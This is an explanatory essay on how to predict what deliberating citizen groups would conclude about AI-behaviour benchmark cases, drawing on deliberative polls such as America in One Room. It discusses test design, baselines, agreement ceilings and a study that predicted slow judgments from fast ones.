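# Predicting deliberated verdicts on items that no group has discussed

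## What is a deliberated verdict, and what would it mean to predict one?

A deliberated verdict is the judgment people reach on a question after learning about it and discussing it with others. Court juries are the familiar example, and since the 1970s political scientists and public authorities have added other formats, such as citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. Researchers now want such verdicts for artificial intelligence too. Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are large sets of cases with an answer key. When a case depends on values, such as whether an assistant should help a landlord trace a former tenant, people have to supply the answer. A quick survey can cover thousands of cases cheaply, but a group that studies and discusses each case can cover very few. Predicting a deliberated verdict means estimating what a group would have concluded about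 a case if it had discussed it, when no group has.

### A deliberative poll from start to finish

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and several days of discussion, and then survey them again with the same questions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. The first one took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people drawn from a national sample spent a weekend on crime policy, as Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell recount in *Considered Opinions*. America in One Room, held in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, followed the same plan with a larger sample and five policy areas instead of one. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

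NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of registered voters, stratified so that the main groups in the population appeared in proportion. Of the 526 who came, 523 stayed to the end. NORC also recruited a control group of 844 voters, who answered essentially the same questionnaire over the same period but had no briefing or discussion. If that month's news had changed everybody's opinions, the control group's opinions would have changed too.

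The participants read a briefing booklet on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. It gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against 47 proposals that presidential candidates or other policy makers were discussing. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee had checked it for balance.

Organisers then randomly assigned the participants to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Moderators, whom the organisers had trained to give no hint of their own views, led the groups through the competing arguments. These 90-minute sessions alternated with plenary sessions of the same length, where experts from rival camps answered questions that the groups had agreed on. With one group session per policy area, each proposal got a little under ten minutes of small-group discussion on average, so calling a verdict "deliberated"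 doesn't mean that participants considered the proposal exhaustively.

Each participant rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) before the weekend and again just before going home. Participants gave their final ratings in a confidential questionnaire, with no vote in the room, so that nobody had to side with the group in public.

The participants' first opinions are the ratings they give before deliberating, and the opinion shift is the difference between the average judgment before and after. The organisers' executive summary, the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, reports some very large shifts. Support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 54% to 39%, support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership (a trade agreement) rose from 47% to 74%, and support for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 43% to 13%. The control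 group's opinions hardly changed. Participants also learned something, as their score on seven factual questions rose from 46% to 60%, while the control group's rose by one point.

A large shift does not always change the answer, though. The summary gives whole-sample support before and after for 22 proposals, and support crossed the 50% line on only three of them (the minimum wage, the trade agreement, and visas for skilled workers, which went from 49% to 57%). Support for the newborn bond fell by 30 points but was short of a majority both before and after. The organisers chose which results to highlight, so 3 in 22 is only a rough guide to the full list. But it suggests how accurate it would be to predict that the first majority will stand, and a more sophisticated method has to beat that.

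A deliberated verdict also depends on when people are asked. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) uses a combined score, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), for the 26 proposals that most sharply divided the parties. On immigration, the participants' average was 4.34 before the weekend, 3.17 at its end and 4.01 ten months later. Across all five areas, the long-term effect on policy opinions seemed to disappear when participants were compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues still think the poll works as a form of consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think when they have just engaged with the arguments, and memories fade once people return to their usual company and media. A sceptic could reply that the unusual setting produced the shift and that the later answers are the real ones, and the data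 cannot settle this. A predictor trained on answers from the last day of the weekend estimates last-day answers, and should not be expected to match what the same people say ten months later.

### Why anyone prefers these verdicts

Most people answering an ordinary survey have barely thought about the question. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, call such responses "top-of-the-head". They define deliberation as weighing considerations through discussion that is informed, balanced, civil, focused on the merits, and open to every view that a significant part of the population holds. Deliberation has a further attraction for AI, because people who disagree about the right answer can still agree that the procedure for reaching it was fair, as Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) point out in *DeliberationBench*. They add that somebody has to write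 the briefing materials, and nobody writes from a neutral standpoint.

### Consensus, majority and average

So far "verdict" has meant the results of the final questionnaires, but other formats produce different kinds of verdict. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* classifies 289 processes that the OECD collected. Citizens' juries bring together 34 people on average for about four days and end in collective recommendations. G1000 meetings, a format used in the Netherlands and Spain, end in votes on proposals. Deliberative polls end in survey opinions and a record of how they changed. These categories overlap. A citizens' assembly, for example, writes its recommendations jointly but usually adopts them by majority vote, often with a minority report attached.

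A consensus is a position that the whole group accepts. A majority is determined by counting separate votes, and *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* describes voting as essentially a way of aggregating individual preferences. An average also combines individual views, but it reflects how strongly each person feels.

These can differ on a single item, meaning one case or question that somebody wants judged. In the opening paragraph, a landlord asks an AI assistant to find a former tenant's new address in public records. Nine invented people discuss whether the assistant should help, then rate their support from 0 to 10. Five think helping is probably fine and give it a 6, while the other four think it is dangerous and give it a 1.

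| How one reads the verdict | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of later votes | 5 of 9 on the favourable side | Yes |
| Average later opinion | 34 ÷ 9 ≈ 3.8, below the midpoint of 5 | No |
| Group consensus | The nine can all accept helping only if the landlord shows a court order | Neither |

The people and the discussion are the same in every row. Milder versions of this occur in real polls. After the Dallas weekend, Republicans' average rating of a proposal to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying for legal residence was 5.32, slightly on the favourable side, yet only 40% of Republicans supported it. Presumably many of them gave ratings at or near the midpoint.

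Asking for a consensus might also change what people think, so the formats could produce different opinions as well as count them differently. *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (2010) reports a Finnish experiment from November 2006 in which 135 people read about, heard experts on and discussed whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. Some groups decided by secret ballot and others had to write a common statement. Opinion changes did not differ systematically between the two formats, although the statement-writing groups learned more. The experiment covered one topic with a small sample, so it could easily have missed a modest difference, but it makes the counting rule look like the larger worry.

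Whoever builds an answer key therefore has to define "verdict" before training anything. For yes-or-no cases, the obvious choice is the majority of votes cast after discussion, since it always gives an answer except in a tie. But it leaves out how strongly people held their views, which was most of what mattered in the landlord's case.

### New items, new people, new subjects

"Predicting a deliberation" can also mean several different jobs. The Dallas poll can illustrate them.

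Predicting a new item means estimating how the same population would have judged a 48th proposal, such as another one on health care, if it had been in the booklet. The predictor can learn from 47 actual verdicts, all from the same sample and style of briefing, some of them on related questions.

Predicting a new person means estimating what a particular voter who stayed at home would have thought about the minimum wage after such a weekend. The item already has a verdict, and only the individual's view is unknown. Ordinary background data seem to help very little. Fishkin and Luskin reviewed earlier deliberative polls and reported that social and demographic characteristics explained almost none of the variation in who changed their mind, or in which direction. Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a group, however, so a method that predicts individuals badly might still get the group's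 verdict right. A method that predicts individuals well can also get the verdict wrong, if it errs slightly in the same direction for everyone on a closely divided item.

Predicting a verdict on a new subject means estimating the outcome of a deliberation on something unlike anything in the training material. There are no verdicts on similar subjects to use as a guide, the briefing contains facts and arguments specific to the subject, and the population may also differ. For example, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests simulated participants using the 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors.

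Filling the gaps in a benchmark is mostly the new-item job. It becomes the new-subject job when the benchmark covers a wide range of subjects, or when someone wants to reuse a predictor on a benchmark it was not built for. The new-person job matters more to pollsters, and is useful for a benchmark only as one possible way to predict the group's verdict.

### The procedure, on a benchmark of 2,200 cases

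Suppose a developer has a benchmark of 2,200 yes-or-no cases about how an AI assistant should behave. At the pace of the Dallas weekend, deliberating on all of them would take about 47 weekends, each with some 500 participants. The developer can pay for 200 cases, which would take between four and five weekends. Existing polls will not supply the rest. Hewitt and colleagues needed deliberated opinions to check whether conversations with AI models move people in the same direction as deliberation does. They got 65 usable proposals from four of the largest American polls, which had 2,460 participants in total.

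The developer's procedure would run as follows.

1. Draw 200 of the 2,200 cases at random. These form the deliberated subset.
2. Put the 200 to real deliberation. Record the participants' first opinions before anyone opens the briefing, and their votes at the end.
3. Train a predictor on, say, 150 of the 200. Training data are the cases whose verdicts the builders use to fit the predictor, which may work from the wording of a case, from first opinions, or from both.
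4. Test the predictor on the other 50. Held-out data are cases whose verdicts the builders keep away from the predictor until this point, so that it cannot score well merely by having memorised the answers.
5. If the test goes well enough, label the remaining 2,000 cases with predicted verdicts and publish the error rate from step 4 alongside them.

The score in step 4 should be compared with a baseline, a simple prediction that takes almost no effort to make. The natural one here is the first-majority baseline, which assumes that deliberation leaves the majority's first opinion unchanged. If two separate groups deliberating on the same case agree only some of the time, we also shouldn't expect the predictor to match either group every time.

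Existing practice departs furthest from the procedure at step 1. Deliberative polls take great care to sample people at random because, as Fishkin and Luskin explain, only a random sample lets one calculate how far the result may be from the truth. The same reasoning applies to cases, but organisers do not choose their questions at random. The Dallas organisers picked policy areas that voters had said they wanted discussed, and proposals that politicians were already promoting. Hewitt and colleagues favoured recent polls and left out issues such as immigration, on which the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Those choices were sensible for their purposes, but if the developer deliberated on the 200 most talked-about cases, a good result on 50 of them would be weak evidence about the 2,000 that nobody was talking about.

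No published study appears to have carried out all five steps on one benchmark. The evidence comes from studies that tried a single step, and from other fields where researchers predict human judgments that are hard to collect from ones that are easier to collect. Even if a predictor passed step 4 comfortably, it would be unclear whether a predicted verdict has the same standing as a real one, because no group would have discussed the items behind 2,000 of the answers.

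## How is a prediction checked against deliberations it has not seen?

The developer in the example has 200 real verdicts and wants to know how often a predictor will be right about the other 2,000 cases. The only direct evidence comes from held-out deliberations, whose verdicts the predictor never saw. A careless test can make a predictor look much better or worse than it is.

### Choosing what to hold back

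Holding out a random share of the answers for testing, as is common in machine learning, works badly here. In the Dallas poll, 523 people rated 47 proposals at the end of the weekend, which makes up to 24,581 final ratings. A predictor trained on a random 80% of these would have about 418 participants' final ratings of every proposal. Averaging them would nearly always give the verdict of the remaining 105 people, but it would be no help with a 48th proposal, which would have no ratings to average. Statisticians call this problem leakage, because information about the test answers has got into the training data.

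A test on unseen items has to hold back all the answers on each item together. Depending on what the predictor is for, the test may also have to hold back everything a group decided, or everything on a subject.

| Held out | What the training data still contain | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Other people's final answers on the same items | The predictor can fill in missing answers on items that people have already deliberated on |
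| Whole items | The same groups' verdicts on other items | It can label new items for those groups |
| Whole groups | Other groups' verdicts, perhaps on the same items | It does not depend on one group's habits |
| Whole subjects | Verdicts on other subjects only | It can label items on a subject for which it has no examples |

The developer needs to hold out at least whole items, since the 2,000 remaining cases are all new. Holding out whole groups matters too, because people who deliberate together share a moderator and hear the same arguments, and a predictor can learn the leanings of particular groups. If each of 20 groups discussed ten cases, holding out all the verdicts of five groups is better than holding out two or three cases from every group.

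The Dallas poll's proposals fall into five policy areas, which would make a test by subject easy. One could train on four areas, test on the fifth, and repeat until each area had served as the test. Suppose a predictor were right 85% of the time on health care when the training data included other health care proposals, and 70% of the time when it didn't. The developer should then expect roughly 70% accuracy in any part of the benchmark that the 200 deliberated cases didn't cover.

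Leakage can happen even when the split between training and test data looks right. A benchmark may contain the landlord's request in three slightly different wordings, and if one of them is in the training data, the other two are not really new. The predictor may also have information during the test that it will lack later. If it uses the organisers' briefing on each item, it will do worse on the 2,000 cases that have no briefing. The results of well-known polls are also online, so a language model whose training text includes reports of the Dallas weekend may reproduce the result instead of predicting it. Only testing on unpublished deliberations, or on ones that took place after the model's training text was collected, rules this out.

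Trying many predictors on the same test items also inflates the best score. Suppose twenty predictors are each correct 80% of the time in the long run, and make their mistakes independently. On a test of 50 items, the luckiest will typically score about 90%. A developer comparing twenty versions should use part of the training data for the comparison, and use the test items only once.

### Why 85% right can be worth nothing

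Suppose deliberation reverses the first majority on 150 of 1,000 test items, which is close to the rate of 3 in 22 in the Dallas summary. The first-majority baseline is then right on 850 items, or 85%, although it contains no information about what deliberation does. A model that is right on 97% of the unchanged items (about 825) and 37% of the reversed ones (about 55) is right on about 880 items, or 88%.

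| | First-majority baseline | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on unchanged items (of 850) | 850 | 825 |
| Right on reversed items (of 150) | 0 | 55 |
| Right overall | 85% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa for "reversed or not" | 0 | 0.42 |

To judge what the model is good for, a developer needs the counts behind its three-point gain in accuracy. The model predicted a reversal on 80 items and was right on 55. On the other 25 the first majority stood, so the model made errors that the baseline would have avoided. It also missed 95 reversals.

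A predictor can be less accurate than the baseline overall and still be useful. One that is right on 84% of the unchanged items and 80% of the reversed ones is right on only 83% overall, yet it finds 120 of the 150 items on which a survey would give the wrong answer. It also wrongly flags 136 unchanged items, which makes it unsuitable for writing labels, but it could help choose which cases to send to a real group.

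Cohen's kappa, the last row of the table, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If two sets of labels agree on a share *o* of the items, and would agree on a share *e* by chance given how often each label occurs, then kappa is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Labelling every item "not reversed" is correct for 85% of items, the same share expected by chance, so the baseline's kappa is 0. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, discusses how such imbalance between labels affects estimates of reliability, and recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing the pattern of disagreements.

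Human panels can also show high agreement that is no better than chance. In *The quality of communication about older patients*, two panels assessed 25 letters of referral. The panels agreed on how well the letter described the patient's actual medical situation for 84% of the letters, but kappa was 0. That would happen if, say, one panel gave every letter the same high mark and the other gave that mark to 21 of the 25.

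The first-majority baseline requires people's first opinions. If the developer has none for the 2,000 cases, the fair comparison is with a cruder baseline, such as giving every case the more common answer in the training data.

### Scoring the shift itself

Counting reversals misses most changes in opinion, because opinions usually shift without reversing. On the newborn bond, a prediction of no change would be scored as fully correct even though support fell 30 points.

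Two similar forecasts can give different verdicts if they fall on opposite sides of 50%. On the minimum wage, support fell from 54% to 39%. Forecasts of 51% and 49% would both have the direction right but badly understate the fall, by 12 and 10 points. Only the 49% forecast would count as a correct verdict.

It therefore helps to report, alongside the verdicts, how often the predictor gets the direction of the shift right and how many points it is off on average. The baseline is a forecast of no shift, and its average error equals the average size of the real shifts. For the minimum wage, the trade agreement, the newborn bond and the skilled-worker visas, the shifts were −15, +27, −30 and +8 points, so the baseline is off by 20 points on average. A predictor that was off by 18 would barely improve on it. A predictor can also match the average shift without forecasting individual shifts well.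 Those four shifts average −2.5 points, so a predictor that forecast a fall of 2.5 points every time would match that average exactly and still be off by 20 points on average.

### The ceiling on any predictor

Panel agreement is how often two separate groups that deliberate on the same item reach the same verdict. If it is below 100%, no predictor can be right every time, because the verdict depends partly on who is in the group.

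A short calculation turns panel agreement into a ceiling. Suppose that each yes-or-no item has one verdict that panels usually reach, and that any panel reaches it with probability *q*, which is the same for every item. Two panels agree if both reach the usual verdict, which has probability *q*², or if both miss it, which has probability (1 − *q*)². If panels agree on 85% of the items, then

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.85.

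Multiplying out gives *q*² − *q* + 0.075 = 0, and the solution above one half is *q* ≈ 0.92. The best possible predictor always gives the usual verdict, so it matches any one panel about 92% of the time. It matches more often than a second panel would, because a second panel sometimes reaches an unusual verdict too.

The 92% ceiling assumes that panels are equally reliable on every item, which is the most favourable case. Suppose instead that panels always agree on 70% of the items and choose between two verdicts at random on the rest. Two panels would still agree on 85% of the items, but the best predictor would now be right on only 85%, made up of the 70% and half of the remainder. For any level of panel agreement, the true ceiling lies between these two extremes.

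| Panel agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 85% | 85% | 92% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 60% | 60% | 72% |

Real polls must fall between the extremes, because sampling alone makes verdicts on close items less repeatable. Suppose that 52% of a population would support a proposal after a weekend like the one in Dallas. A random sample of 523 people would show a majority in favour about 82% of the time, and two such samples would agree about 70% of the time. At 57% support, two samples would almost always agree.

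If panel agreement is 85% and panels are equally reliable throughout, no model could have scored more than about 92%, so the model with 88% has covered three of the seven points between the baseline and the ceiling. Its 37% on reversed items also looks much better, because even the best possible predictor would be right on only half of those items. Under the same assumptions, panels would usually reverse the first majority on about 82 of the 1,000 items, and any one panel would reverse about 75 of those. It would also reverse about 75 of the other 918 by accident, so half of its 150 reversals would be ones that a second panel probably wouldn't repeat. A score well above the ceiling suggests leakage.

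Agreement between individual people is a different quantity, and a predictor can legitimately exceed it. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images without discussing them. Pairs gave exactly the same score 58% of the time on average, but an automatic judge matched the majority of the four 68% of the time. A majority is a steadier target than one annotator because individual errors partly cancel out, and the same is true of panels. If *q* were 0.92 and the developer used the majority verdict of three panels for each test item, the ceiling would rise to about 98%, at three times the cost.

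The formula covers only plain accuracy on yes-or-no items. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) proposes a more general approach, which uses the annotators' labels to simulate human performance on any measure the researchers choose. One reason to do this is that the agreement rate would be the same whether annotators disagreed mostly on the items that matter most or mostly on items that hardly matter. In the paper's test, one classifier matched the simulated humans to within statistical error, so those labels could not have shown that another classifier was better.

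### How consistent real panels are

In *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes. One panel settled its disagreements in person. In the other four, which worked remotely, the three members reviewed each disputed image in turn until they agreed on a grade. Weighted kappa between each remote panel and the in-person panel was 0.948, 0.943, 0.921 and 0.963.

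These values are very high, but they aren't percentages of identical verdicts. Kappa corrects for chance, and this study's quadratic weighting counts a two-grade disagreement as four times as serious as a one-grade disagreement. More importantly, retina specialists have similar training and look for visible signs that their field has agreed on. People discussing whether an assistant should help the landlord don't share training or agreed signs, so I would treat these figures as an upper limit for benchmarks about values.

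Wikipedia offers a case closer to value judgments. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Wikipedia editors label edits as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith, then discuss which label should stand for the group. To check these labels, the researchers compared them on 90 edits with labels from Wikilabels, an older system in which a single editor judges each edit alone. The two systems gave different labels on 33 edits, 27 of them on damage and 18 on intent (some differed on both). Five editors who had not taken part and didn't know the earlier labels then judged those 33 edits over a week through Wikipedia's ordinary consensus process. Their verdicts tended to match the Wikibench labels more often than the Wikilabels ones.

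That is reasonable evidence that discussion brought the labels closer to what another group of editors would decide, but it gives no overall rate of panel agreement, because the five editors never judged the 57 edits on which the two systems agreed. The sample was also unusually hard, because Kuo and colleagues wanted edits that would provoke discussion. They drew 60 of the 90 from edits that earlier labellers had marked as unsure or whose label conflicted with what later happened to the edit, though such edits made up only about a quarter of the pool. A random sample, with every edit judged twice, would have answered the developer's question.

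Few researchers collect that kind of evidence, even in medicine, where expert panels often supply the reference diagnosis for testing a new method. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* reviewed 81 such studies. Only 17 reported a kappa or an agreement percentage, and just seven of those concerned the panel's joint decision. The review recommends having the panel judge a sample of patients again without access to its first judgments. This takes few resources, but it only measures whether the same panel is consistent. Having a separate panel judge the sample also shows how much the verdicts depend on who the members are.

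*Eustachian tube dysfunction* shows how to build in such a check with little extra work. The researchers split six experts on a disorder of the middle ear into two panels and randomly divided the patients between them, but gave 20 patients to both. The developer could do the same with 20 of the 200 cases, though so few would give only a rough estimate. If the two panels agreed on 17 of them, the 95% interval for panel agreement would be about 64% to 95%, and the highest possible ceiling could be from 76% to 97%.

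*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* says that the results of a deliberative poll represent what the whole public would think under good conditions. If so, a second random sample with the same briefing should end up with much the same opinions, so repeating a poll would test the claim directly. The nearest thing to such a test is an early online poll that ran in parallel with a face-to-face one. Stanford News Service's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues* reported that the results "closely match", and Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar (2004) wrote up the comparison in *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy*. But the two samples deliberated in different formats, so any gap between them would mix the effect of the format with the effect of having different people. Closely matching averages can also give opposite verdicts, as 49% and 51% support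 do.

Two citizens' juries run for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* provide a cleaner repetition. They followed the same five-day programme, with the same materials, presentations and pair of facilitators, and considered the same four uses of AI, in stroke care, kidney transplants, recruitment and criminal justice. This is the right design for measuring panel agreement, but four items are far too few. Even if two juries agree on all four, the 95% interval for their agreement rate starts at about 51%. Morrell, Johnson and Black say in *Mini-Public Replication* that research on deliberation has made too little use of replication. Their own study repeats an earlier analysis on citizen panels from a later year, so it tests a theory about how people deliberate and doesn't measure whether two panels agree on the same question.

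### Whether the predictor's confidence means anything

Many predictors give a probability with each answer. A predictor is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that about 80% of the items to which it gives an 80% chance of a yes turn out to be yes. With calibrated probabilities, the developer can tell which of the 2,000 labels to doubt.

Calibration is not enough on its own. In the example of 1,000 items with 150 reversals, a predictor that gives every first majority an 85% chance of surviving is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which items are more likely to be reversed. Another predictor gives a 95% chance to 800 items and a 45% chance to the other 200. If the first majority survives on 760 of the 800 and 90 of the 200, this predictor is also perfectly calibrated, and the 200 items it gave a 45% chance contain 110 of the 150 reversals.

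The Brier score captures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The uniform 85% forecast scores about 0.128 and the more discriminating predictor about 0.088. Panel agreement limits this score as well. When panels split evenly on an item, the best possible forecast is 50%, and a confident prediction is a mistake even if it happens to match the panel's answer.

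### What a test of 50 items can show

Suppose the predictor is right on 40 of the 50 held-out cases. The 95% Wilson interval for its long-run accuracy is about 67% to 89%. If it were right on 160 of 200, the interval would be about 74% to 85%. If the first-majority baseline scores 85%, 50 cases are too few to tell whether the predictor is clearly worse than the baseline or slightly better.

Comparing the model and the baseline on the same items is more efficient, because only the items on which they differ matter. The model with 88% differs from the baseline on 80 items in 1,000 and is right on 55 of them. In a test of 50 items, they would differ on about four. Even if the model were right on all four, chance alone would give all four to one side or the other one time in eight. In a test of 200, they would differ on about 16, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would happen by chance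 about one time in five. So the developer, with 200 verdicts in all, probably couldn't prove this model's real advantage over copying the first majority.

Reversed items are even scarcer. A test of 50 items would contain seven or eight of them. If the predictor were right on three out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 14% to 69%. Estimating that accuracy to within ten points either way would take about 90 reversed items, and so about 600 deliberated test cases. Small samples also make calibration hard to measure. If ten test items fall into the 80% band and eight of them turn out as predicted, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 49% to 94%.

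Cross-validation gets more test cases out of the same verdicts. The developer divides the 200 cases into five sets of 40, trains on four sets and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every case has been tested once. This tests the method on 200 cases instead of 50, with about 30 reversals. It estimates how well the method works when trained on 160 cases, so the final predictor, trained on all 200, should do at least about as well. The sets have to follow the same rules about whole items, groups and subjects as a single split.

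All these intervals assume that each item is independent evidence, but items discussed by the same group are not independent. *Deliberative Distortions*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examines claims that small groups tend to make their members' views more alike, push them towards an extreme, or let some members dominate. If one persuasive person dominates a group, all ten of its verdicts may lean the same way, and a predictor that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about others.

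Survey statisticians account for correlated errors within a group by calculating a smaller effective sample size. If each group discusses *m* items and the predictor's errors within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* items are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 200 items, ten to a group, and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 105, and the interval around 80% widens from 74–85% to 71–87%. Giving each group five items would raise the effective sample size to about 143, but the developer would have to recruit twice as many groups.

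## How well do quicker judgments predict deliberated ones?

The developer has deliberated verdicts on 200 cases and needs some information about the other 2,000. Quick human judgments are the obvious source, because a survey can collect first opinions on every case in the benchmark. Researchers have tried three ways to approximate deliberated verdicts more closely. They have trained algorithms to predict people's slow answers with the help of quick ones, used regression to estimate what the public would think if everyone were well informed, and checked whether a ten-minute conversation with a language model moves opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll.

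### Fifteen seconds, then four minutes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) appear to have made the earliest direct attempt to predict slow judgments from fast ones, in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They call a judgment fast if it takes about 30 seconds or less, and slow if it involves lengthy reasoning, research or discussion. The two sometimes agree, as when a student can tell in seconds that an online lecture is inaudible. But the student may need hours of checking to discover that a clear and engaging lecture is full of errors. At five hours per lecture, nobody can collect millions of slow judgments to train an algorithm. Fast judgments are easy to collect, and websites already record huge numbers of them as clicks and likes.

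The plan was therefore to collect a few slow judgments and many fast ones, and to have an algorithm learn when a fast answer predicts the slow one well. Ought, a research organisation, ran the study with Oxford University researchers. Its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describes the fast answers as noisy labels for the slow ones.

The researchers built two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, people judged, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. In the Politifact task, people judged whether a statement by a politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. Professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact, an American website, had already ruled on each statement.

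Participants gave their answers as probabilities. On a Fermi question they had 15 seconds for the fast answer, another 60 to revise it into a medium answer, and another 180 to reach the slow one. The Politifact limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants could stop early, so some slow answers took only half a minute.

619 people gave 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions, and 594 people gave 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political statements from Politifact. A third of the Fermi judgments were slow, or about 2.6 per question. If the same proportion of the Politifact judgments were slow, each statement had only about 1.5. Most participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities. The researchers had tried paying crowd workers in a pilot, but found it hard to design a payment that discouraged both lazy answers of 50% and looking up the Fermi answers.

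The slow judgments in this study were only partly deliberated. People thought about matters of fact for a few minutes, without a briefing or anyone to argue with.

### What the algorithms had to predict

Write *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) for the probability that person *u* gives on question *q* at stage *t*, where *t* is 0 for the fast answer, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. Write *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, *t*) for the algorithm's prediction of it. The test set *T* is a collection of question-person pairs, and the algorithm should make the mean squared error over their slow answers as small as possible:

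(1 / |*T*|) × Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]², summed over every pair (*q*, *u*) in *T*.

The target is the person's answer, whether or not it is true. An algorithm that correctly predicts that the whale weighs more than 50,000 kg does badly if the person was confident that it weighs less.

Most of the algorithms used collaborative filtering, the technique behind film recommendations, which predicts one person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Evans and colleagues tried two standard versions and two based on neural networks. Their other, simpler algorithm was a Bayesian regression that pooled everybody's answers to a question and estimated how those answers would change with more time, ignoring who gave them and what the question was about.

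For comparison, they also scored a constant guess of 50% and two "clairvoyant" predictions that used the truth about each statement. One was that everybody would give the right answer with complete confidence. The other, the clairvoyant mean, was the average probability that people assign to true statements if the statement was true, or to false statements if it was false.

To simulate a budget spent mostly on fast judgments, the researchers hid many of the slower ones from the training data. In the version that hid the most, 90% of the question-person pairs kept only the fast answer, 7% kept the fast and medium answers, and 3% kept all three.

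| Mean squared error (lower is better) | Fermi, no slow answers hidden | Fermi, 97% hidden | Politifact, no slow answers hidden | Politifact, 97% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Nearest-neighbour collaborative filtering | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Matrix-based (SVD) collaborative filtering | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
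| Pooled Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Clairvoyant mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

On Fermi questions, the best algorithm cut the squared error from 0.138 to 0.098, or by 29%. The square root of this error gives the typical miss, which fell from about 37 percentage points to about 31. On Politifact, the best algorithm cut the error from 0.137 to 0.123, or by 10%, and the typical miss fell by about two points.

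Hiding 97% of the slow judgments raised prediction error less than one might expect. The best Fermi error rose to 0.112, which keeps about two thirds of the improvement over guessing 50%. The best Politifact error rose to 0.127, which keeps about 70% of a much smaller improvement. This looks encouraging for the developer, who has real verdicts on 9% of the benchmark. But the fast and slow judgments in this study differed less than the researchers had hoped, which made it easier to substitute one for the other.

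The clairvoyant rows show that predicting people's judgments is very different from predicting the truth. Complete confidence in the right answer gave an error of 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on Politifact, far worse than guessing 50%, because people are often unsure or wrong. On Fermi, the pooled regression even beat the clairvoyant mean, presumably because other people's answers to a question indicated how hard or misleading it was, which the truth alone does not. On Politifact, the clairvoyant mean beat every algorithm, so a predictor that could work out whether the statements were true would have helped. That would not help with a case like the landlord's request, which has no fact-checker's ruling to predict.

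All these errors have a minimum because people's slow answers differ, just as panel agreement limits how well a predictor of verdicts can do. If slow answers to a question have a standard deviation of 0.3, a predictor that gave their average exactly would still have a mean squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. If answers to the Fermi questions varied about that much, the pooled regression's error was already close to the lowest possible for an algorithm that cannot tell people apart. A group's verdict varies less than one person's answer, so the same method might predict verdicts better, but the study did not test that.

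### The researchers' own diagnosis

Evans and colleagues say their dataset is unlikely to be good for testing predictions of deliberated judgments. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones on average, but by less than expected. People tended to start near 50% and grow more confident in one direction or the other, and confident fast answers rarely changed. They suggest using a task that needs more thought and research, in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little.

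It was also hard to tell which participants were better. The median participant answered only five questions, and the researchers could not rule out that the best two thirds of participants were all equally good. Collaborative filtering depends on stable differences between people, so it had little information to use. Many answers were also uninformative, because easy questions drew answers of 95–100% and very hard ones 50–55%. Evans and colleagues recommend asking each person more questions and collecting responses that carry more information than a single probability, such as a rating or a written review.

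The remaining problem, which matters most for a benchmark, is that no algorithm could predict from the wording which questions would be hard, although they varied a lot in difficulty. The researchers attribute this to having fewer than 2,500 questions and to the difficulty of the task itself. They note that a model that relies only on other human judgments cannot generalise to questions that no human has answered.

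They also collected data for a task closer to a value judgment, in which researchers rated how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but they had too few volunteers to use the data.

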